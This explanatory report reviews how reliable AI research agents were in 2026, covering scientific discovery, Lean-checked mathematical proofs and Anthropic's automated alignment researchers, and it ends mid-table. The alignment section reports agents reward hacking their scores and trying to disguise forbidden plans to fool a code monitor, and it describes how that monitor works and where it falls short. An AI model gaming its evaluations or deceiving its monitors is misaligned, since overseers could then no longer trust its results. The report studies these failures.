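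Kosmos was accurate 79.4% of the time overall. It was usually right about what the data showed or what a paper had found, but it was wrong in about four out of ten cases when it explained what the findings meant. If errors were independent, a conclusion that needed one correct statement of each of these three types would have all three only 41% of the time.

With only 19 interpretive statements, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and three reports may not represent Kosmos's usual work. But Kosmos's lower accuracy on interpretation than on analysis fits what Fei and colleagues found in other agents, which often drew the wrong conclusion from sound evidence. A user could save time by provisionally accepting the analysis and concentrating on checking the interpretation. The report would be more useful if Kosmos marked its doubtful statements, as AlphaFold marks doubtful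 parts of a protein.

The Kosmos team also presents seven discoveries, in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Three reproduce findings from unpublished manuscripts or preprints that Kosmos did not access during its runs, and the team considers the other four new. The three reproductions resemble the Imperial test and have a similar weakness, because a language model may have learned about a preprint in training even if it never opens it during a run.

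### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR systems to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists have turned some into tools for editing genes, so a similar system could be valuable. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system's enzymes did.

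The dispute is about who found the system first and how. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), CNN reported the objections of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

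Anthropic had already said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If that is right, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents through those conversations. It doesn't settle how much people steered the search, because someone who knows the field can point agents at a promising family of enzymes without having seen anyone's unpublished results. In that case, the agents would have contributed less to the discovery than their number and hours suggest.

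Both groups may also have found the system independently. Anyone who looks for CRISPR-like patterns in the same public databases is likely to find some of the same candidates. In that case the overlap is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the pattern really is in the data. Finding out what the enzymes do would still take laboratory work.

A match with unpublished work counted as Co-Scientist's great success at Imperial, but a similar match at Copenhagen led to doubts about whether the discovery was new. The main difference is that the Imperial researchers set the question themselves and knew beforehand that they were running a test. Even so, the 2023 paper complicated the Imperial result. Outsiders would need the full instructions that people gave the agents, the agents' logs and a dated record of what each group knew to settle such a case. A literature search can't settle it because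 the work is unpublished.

### Animals, patients and other laboratories

The drug results have not gone far beyond experiments in cells. Gottweis and colleagues call their leukaemia experiments a viability check and warn that a drug can fail in the body for many reasons, including poor absorption and harm to other tissues. Vorinostat has the advantage that doctors know its side effects, because US regulators have approved it for a cancer. But cancer patients may accept side effects that would be intolerable in a drug taken for years to treat liver disease.

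There is some animal evidence for ripasudil on a related problem. In *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, researchers injected the drug into the eyes of mice with laser damage that causes new blood vessels to grow, as in wet macular degeneration. The higher dose reduced the volume of cells linked to scarring by more than 40%. Robin proposed ripasudil for the dry form and for a different reason, so the study supports the drug's potential in eye disease but doesn't test Robin's hypothesis.

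Most of these results also haven't been independently replicated. Gottweis and colleagues repeated each cell experiment three times and report that every replication succeeded, but replication by another laboratory, with its own cells and drug stocks, would be a stricter test. Peltz, Penadés and Costa, who led the liver and gene-transfer studies, all co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper. This doesn't make their experiments wrong, but nobody outside the collaboration has yet reported how often Co-Scientist's suggestions fail.

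The gene-transfer mechanism has the strongest experimental support of all these results, but Co-Scientist had no part in the experiments. The Imperial team published them in *Cell* in 2025, separately from the paper on Co-Scientist. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* lists both papers.

Wider use may supply the missing failure rates. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it would open a version of Co-Scientist to individual researchers. US national laboratories and companies such as Bayer Crop Science already had previews. If researchers tested the top ten hypotheses from each run alongside ten from human experts and published every result, they would learn more about its reliability than the three biomedical studies have shown so far.

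## Mathematical proofs by AI, checked by computer

Research agents have their best record in mathematics. In 2026 they proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and a program has checked every step of many of the proofs. These agents run on language models, as do the agents that audits of AI-written papers found had misdescribed their own experiments. But when a mathematical result comes with a proof that a computer can check, readers don't have to trust the model.

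### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians who want a computer to check a proof mostly write it in Lean, the proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. The following proof, adapted from an example in *Lean (proof assistant)*, shows that if two statements are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
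  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any statements p and q, "p and q" implies "q and p". The second line assumes "p and q" and names this assumption h. The third takes q from the right half of h and p from the left half, and combines them in that order. If someone put p before q instead, Lean would report an error, because the first part has to be a proof of q.

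Longer proofs work the same way. Each step must follow from assumptions, definitions or theorems that Lean has already accepted, and a core program called the kernel makes the final check. The kernel accepts only proofs in which every step follows, regardless of how a proof was found or how many times an AI failed before finding it.

Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Because AI can now translate proofs into this form, Lean has become a practical way to check new research.

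### What Lean leaves to people

According to Lean's language reference, Lean's acceptance of a theorem guarantees only that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in anything the file imports. An author could therefore add the theorem itself as an axiom, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

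The reference describes a stricter tool, called comparator, for high-risk cases, which Lean's developers say include "unaligned AI". A person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, in case the code is malicious. Finally, it has a checker replay the proof outside that environment and confirms that the proof establishes the trusted statement.

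Even comparator can't tell whether the trusted statement says what the person meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier would be worse. If the condition were "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would meet it, and Lean would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

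A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such errors in a short statement. But some statements are long because they depend on definitions that are not yet in mathlib, Lean's main library. Xena reports that one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines to state. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library written by AI. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The post's author has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

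According to the post, the best evidence for Axiom's definitions is that the proof succeeded. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument, but a successful proof wouldn't reveal a definition that was too broad, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large formalisation effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

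Lean also doesn't check whether a paper follows academic norms, such as crediting earlier work. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, August 2026) reported complaints from mathematicians about the company's conduct. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

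### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they cover 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Some solve a problem outright and others only make progress on it. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). So although people chose the problems, they gave little help with most of the proofs.

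TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports the number of attempts, which developers seldom disclose. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is weak evidence about reliability because, unlike wrong weather forecasts, the failed attempts weren't published as claims. Reliability depends on how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct.

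The results include a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and a faster way to multiply matrices. Both have Lean proofs. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the results held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals stem from one error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not have been in one of those. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign.

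When Xena discussed the release five weeks later, there were still three retractions. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but it is a minimum, because few people can have worked through the informal proofs in that time. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. If the 13% figure also holds for the manuscripts, Lean code covers the main result in about 39% of them. By mid-November, people had not yet run all the recommended tests on many of these, although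 the post gives no reason to expect failures.

A smaller mismatch occurred later in October, when OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Readers who want to know what a computer has checked therefore have to read the statement in the code rather than the paper's abstract.

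### VP ≠ VNP

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of algebraic calculation, VP and VNP, are different. His conjecture is easiest to understand through two formulas that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table with n rows, each formula adds up every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign, and the permanent gives them all a plus. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs make it possible to compute the determinant in roughly n³ operations, or 8,000 for 20 rows. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for the permanent, and the best known one takes about 2ⁿ operations.

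VP contains the formulas that can be computed by adding and multiplying in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP includes all of VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. Showing that the permanent cannot be computed within that limit would prove that the two classes differ. (Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 needs a different formula, because plus and minus are then the same.) Whether VP and VNP differ is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

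Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

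Both proofs give a minimum number of steps for the permanent. Anthropic's bound is:

steps ≥ 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

OpenAI's bound is the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). That power is 2 when n is 256, and 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The power grows very slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, as the conjecture requires. The bound is still far below 2ⁿ, and the permanent's true difficulty is unknown. But 新智元 reports that for more than 40 years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent higher than about n² log n.

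Aaronson (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026) thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Each has a difficult compression step and ends with diagonalisation, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. This is surprising because a long-running research programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant mainly with tools from that field. Claude evidently did more than complete a plan people had already worked out.

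No mathematician had read the whole of Anthropic's proof when it came out. This hardly matters for correctness, because Lean had checked each step, which Aaronson considers a much higher standard than journals normally apply. People still have to confirm that the Lean definitions of VP, VNP and the permanent match Valiant's, but those definitions should be a very small part of the 73,000 lines.

They also have to judge how much the theorem matters. Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far, but says it provides no technique for settling P versus NP. An ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which may give it shortcuts that addition and multiplication alone don't allow. Aaronson raised his confidence that P and NP differ from 95% to 96%.

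### An attack on a signature scheme

Some mathematical work can be checked well without a proof assistant. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would then take 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

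HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They knew HAWK best and had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works. They could decide quickly because an attack is a definite procedure that other experts can follow. The claim that a scheme is secure is much harder to check, and HAWK's two years without a successful attack turned out to be weak evidence of its security. HAWK was not yet in use, so the weakness did no harm.

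The result is weaker evidence about autonomy than OpenAI's single-prompt proofs, because a researcher took part and may have contributed important ideas.

### Correct results and understanding

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that a solved problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The proxy used to work fairly well because someone who solved a hard problem had usually learned a lot about it, but an AI can produce the solution without anyone learning much.

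The October release soon provided an example. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the unique games conjecture for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* as calling the AI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and that some citations were irrelevant. Length can be as much of an obstacle as bad writing. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the November proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, about seven times as many as all of mathlib.

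Even before AI, people could check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student on a difficult handwritten proof until he was sure of every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none.

One reply to the medallists is that a correct answer is valuable even if nobody understands the proof. Hales says he cares about the reliability of mathematics in support of science and civilisation. For example, researchers had already shown that if the unique games conjecture is true, many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. The AI's proof makes all of those results unconditional, even if it is unpleasant to read.

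A stronger reply is that understanding can come after the proof, and sooner than it used to. OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is dated 25 October. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. OpenAI also arranged for three specialists, including two who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study the proof. This answers the medallists well for results that many experts care about, but less well for the rest of the 372 problems, since there may be too few specialists with time to work through them all. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

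AI can also help people read the proofs. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for two key properties of a construction in the unique games paper, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through the text. But Lean checks only the formal proof, so readers have to judge the accuracy of such explanations themselves.

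## Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

Agents did best in mathematics, where a program could check their proofs. Alignment research has no such program, but progress on some of its problems can be scored numerically. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which copies of Claude tried to raise such a score. Anthropic ran both studies, partly through its research fellowship, and sells the model that did the research. Claude models also did much of the checking in the second study.

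### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of the guidance they give will be wrong. Researchers study this problem by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels a set of training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to outperform its teacher by using what it already knows instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.

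This is the problem that Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave to Claude in the first study, published in April 2026. The models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The student had about eight times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the teacher. The score was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

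Each term is an accuracy on test examples, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A student that gets 55% right is worse than its teacher and scores −0.25. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, points out that a student would score 0 if it imitated its teacher perfectly, including the teacher's flaws.

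### Nine agents and two researchers

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each could train models, read the others' findings and code, and submit predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing the weight given to each training example, but no fixed procedure. For comparison, two of the study's researchers had spent a week on the same problem.

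| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 hours of agent work in total |
| Cost | Not given | About $18,000, including computing |
| Methods | Tuned four published methods | Could try anything |

In the example above, a student would have 64.6% accuracy at 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97, the latter almost as good as a student trained on correct labels.

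The agents were probably not much cheaper than the two researchers. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second study. The agents reached a better result, but the comparison favours them because the two researchers only tuned existing methods. A person free to invent new methods, with 800 hours and the same server, might have scored far above 0.23.

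Some of the agents' methods are simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at a slower learning rate. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be right by comparing the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction. It then trains the student on the resulting probabilities and uses the student's answers to improve the estimates. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them.

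### Mathematics, code and a production model

The 0.97 overstates how well the best method would do on fresh examples. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence.

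They took two of the agents' methods and applied them to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They adjusted settings for the new tasks but didn't change the methods. Anthropic reports these scores:

| | Chat replies | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not given | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method worked on both new tasks, and its lower score, on code, was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

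The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the way they asked the model for its own opinion, which gave a signal too weak to correct many labels. They tried only one simple way of asking, so a better one might still work.

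Accounts differ on which method failed. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this, but the full report identifies it as the label-probability method, which had scored 0.78. Nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a production model. The failure is still informative because the 0.78 method had scored more than three times as high as the humans, yet it produced no measurable gain in a realistic setting.

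### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also reward hacked. Some found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the right label, so they didn't need the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Others trained many near-identical models and kept the one that scored best by chance, or used the scoring server's replies to work out some of the hidden answers.

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove opportunities for such shortcuts but had not predicted any of these. When they closed one, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the affected entries.

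Testing on harder or less familiar examples, the usual safeguard, didn't reliably expose the problem. In mathematics and coding, the test data meant to be different contained the same accidental patterns, so methods that exploited them still scored well. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets. For the same reason, they ran the main search only on chat replies, which were harder to game, and kept mathematics and code for the later test.

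### Ten alignment failures and one score

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), is closer to the everyday work of making a model safer. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. The study treated each failure separately and used three to five public benchmarks to measure it.

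Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short description of it, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agent had to finalise its description before seeing any results, and a monitor rejected methods whose code didn't match the description. This addresses one of the main faults that auditors found in papers by The AI Scientist and similar agents.

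For each benchmark, the share of the safety gap closed is:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 60%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 31%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others.

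A check by Chen and colleagues supports this design. When they scored a team on just one benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others for the same failure. The agents had improved the model's answers to one test without making it generally more resistant to prompt injection.

With several benchmarks, the agents made progress on all ten failures. The figures below come from the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, and the last column covers the seven failures for which human researchers also proposed methods:

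| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception (saying what the model "knows" to be false, under pressure) | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request in disguise) | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – |
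| Power seeking | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with the user) | 26% | 12% |

Most of the agents' methods refined published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. The agents' best method for reducing deception and the best human one both record the model's answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the prompt adds pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying something else. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the prompt is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

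### New benchmarks, audits and larger models

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The team also used the agents' methods to retrain models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, and these improved too.

A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the tested model's worst response from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri shares no questions with the benchmarks, and the team had not used it to choose methods. The trained models were safer in almost every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so an error common to Claude models could affect both the agents and the audit. Still, these checks are much stronger than those the first study had before it moved to new tasks.

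They also suggest that much of the competition for first place was wasted. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

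Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Above that, higher benchmark scores brought little or no extra safety. Noise may be part of the reason, since a benchmark has about 200 test examples on average and a model with a true score of 75% can easily get 72% or 78%. If the model started from 50%, those two scores differ by 12 percentage points in the share of the gap closed. Chen and colleagues also audited only four methods for each of these failures, and they accept that the gains may have continued too slowly for the test to detect.

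The methods also weakened some of the models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but the check was loose. With 200 test prompts for following instructions, it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten are. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic's claim in its summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too generous.

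### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours.

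The people and the agents had different tasks, because people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents could see each score and try again. A run that tries 150 methods in 48 hours makes about three attempts an hour, or roughly 20 in 6.4 hours. Seeing the scores was especially important because a method that helps on two benchmarks but does nothing on a third gets zero. An agent could find which benchmark caused a zero and fix the method, but a person could not. Every human idea for social bias and reward hacking scored zero. The only human idea for power seeking failed the capability check, and the person who proposed it had no chance to correct it either.

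The agents' figure is also higher because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, whereas the team trained the model three times with each human idea, so no human score depended on one lucky run. Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and humans' scores as directly comparable.

Anthropic's summary is less careful. One of its charts shows automated researchers closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%, but it compares the average of the agents' best methods over several runs with the average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best results from each group gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the humans, a much smaller lead. A fairer experiment would let people see their scores and revise their ideas, or compare each person's idea with an agent's first attempt.

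The costs were again similar. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the processors for training, and one human idea cost up to $1,200. Anthropic got about 150 tested ideas for roughly the price of one untested idea, which is probably the agents' clearest advantage.

It is less clear whether people should choose where agents start. In the first study, a team whose agents were given different starting directions did much better than a team without them, but the study compared only one team of each kind. The team without starting directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score. In the second study, Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams on jailbreaks. Seven had no human idea, seven shared one, and seven had a different human idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference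 could be chance. Starting from five ideas made the search more varied at first, but the agents drifted back to one family of methods within about 20 attempts.

### What the monitors caught

The second study blocked some of the first one's shortcuts. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer work out answers by changing one prediction at a time. The operating system kept them from reading the hidden test data. Before any training, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

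After each run, Claude models also read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to fool the monitor. Some transcripts fall into more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method.

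The 2.4% rate is a minimum. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the monitor on transcripts with known cheating, so we can't tell how much it missed. The monitor also depends on agents writing down what they intend. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. We also can't tell whether agents became more honest between the studies, because the first study gives no comparable figure.

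Luck also inflates results without any cheating. An agent that tries 150 slightly different methods and reports the best one gets much the same boost from noise as one that submits the same method repeatedly, but the monitor flags only the second.

### Training an early Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

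This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on small models. The score came from Petri, which was an independent check in those tests but was now the target. Sonnet 5 could see which solutions did well on the audit and build on them, while Anthropic had trained the released model for many purposes besides fixing these ten failures. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that ratio means little because the production procedure has to cover much more.

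Anthropic presents the test as a step towards weaker models aligning their stronger successors. However, the gap in ability between the two models was very small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

A related experiment shows how much the outcome depends on what people think to measure. Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents a week to make an open model with 32 billion parameters safer on ten kinds of harm, again scored by Petri. The best accepted version scored 21.6 out of 100, and the mean Petri rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9. Another version scored 48.0, but a check the team had set up in advance rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. That check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without it, the winner would have been a much less helpful model that looked more than twice as safe. A second run, on a model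 with 72 billion parameters, had the same problem.

### A narrower title and the missing replications

The paper on the second study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". It also changes the claim that the methods preserve general capability to say that they "largely" preserve it. Its abstract now calls the human methods "one-shot", as the introduction did from the start. The main results are the same in both versions, but the new wording describes them more accurately, given the drops in instruction following and the terms of the human comparison.

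Chen and colleagues list further limits. The benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody tested whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. The methods may have damaged abilities that the team didn't measure. The 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and many alignment questions have no agreed score.

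Independent replication would help with several of these. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of either. OpenAI's published success rates for its own agents cover its researchers' tasks in general, not alignment in particular.

The closest work outside Anthropic seems to be PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small models to do better on general benchmarks, not safety ones. According to the blog post *To Train or To Game*, the highest average score was 23.2%, from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that was repeatedly penalized for gaming the benchmark. The best run that followed all the rules came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored lower, not much above what good prompting can achieve without training.

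## What separates the reliable cases from the unreliable ones

Some of Anthropic's agents cheated on their scores, while an agent in mathematics wrote hundreds of proofs, nearly all of which are still accepted. Predictive tools vary just as widely in reliability. The table compares twelve cases from the earlier sections.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who acted | Checker | What survived | When errors surfaced |
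|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | People | People | Measured structures | 90% of its most confident residues were within 2 Å | Within months, at CASP |
| Learned weather models | People | People | The weather | Smaller errors than physics-based models on most measures | Within 15 days |
| First Epic sepsis model | People | Clinicians | Patients' records, seldom compared | 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis | After three years |
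| Covid-19 scan models | People | People | Mostly images from the training source | 0 of 61 were fit for clinical use | Within months |
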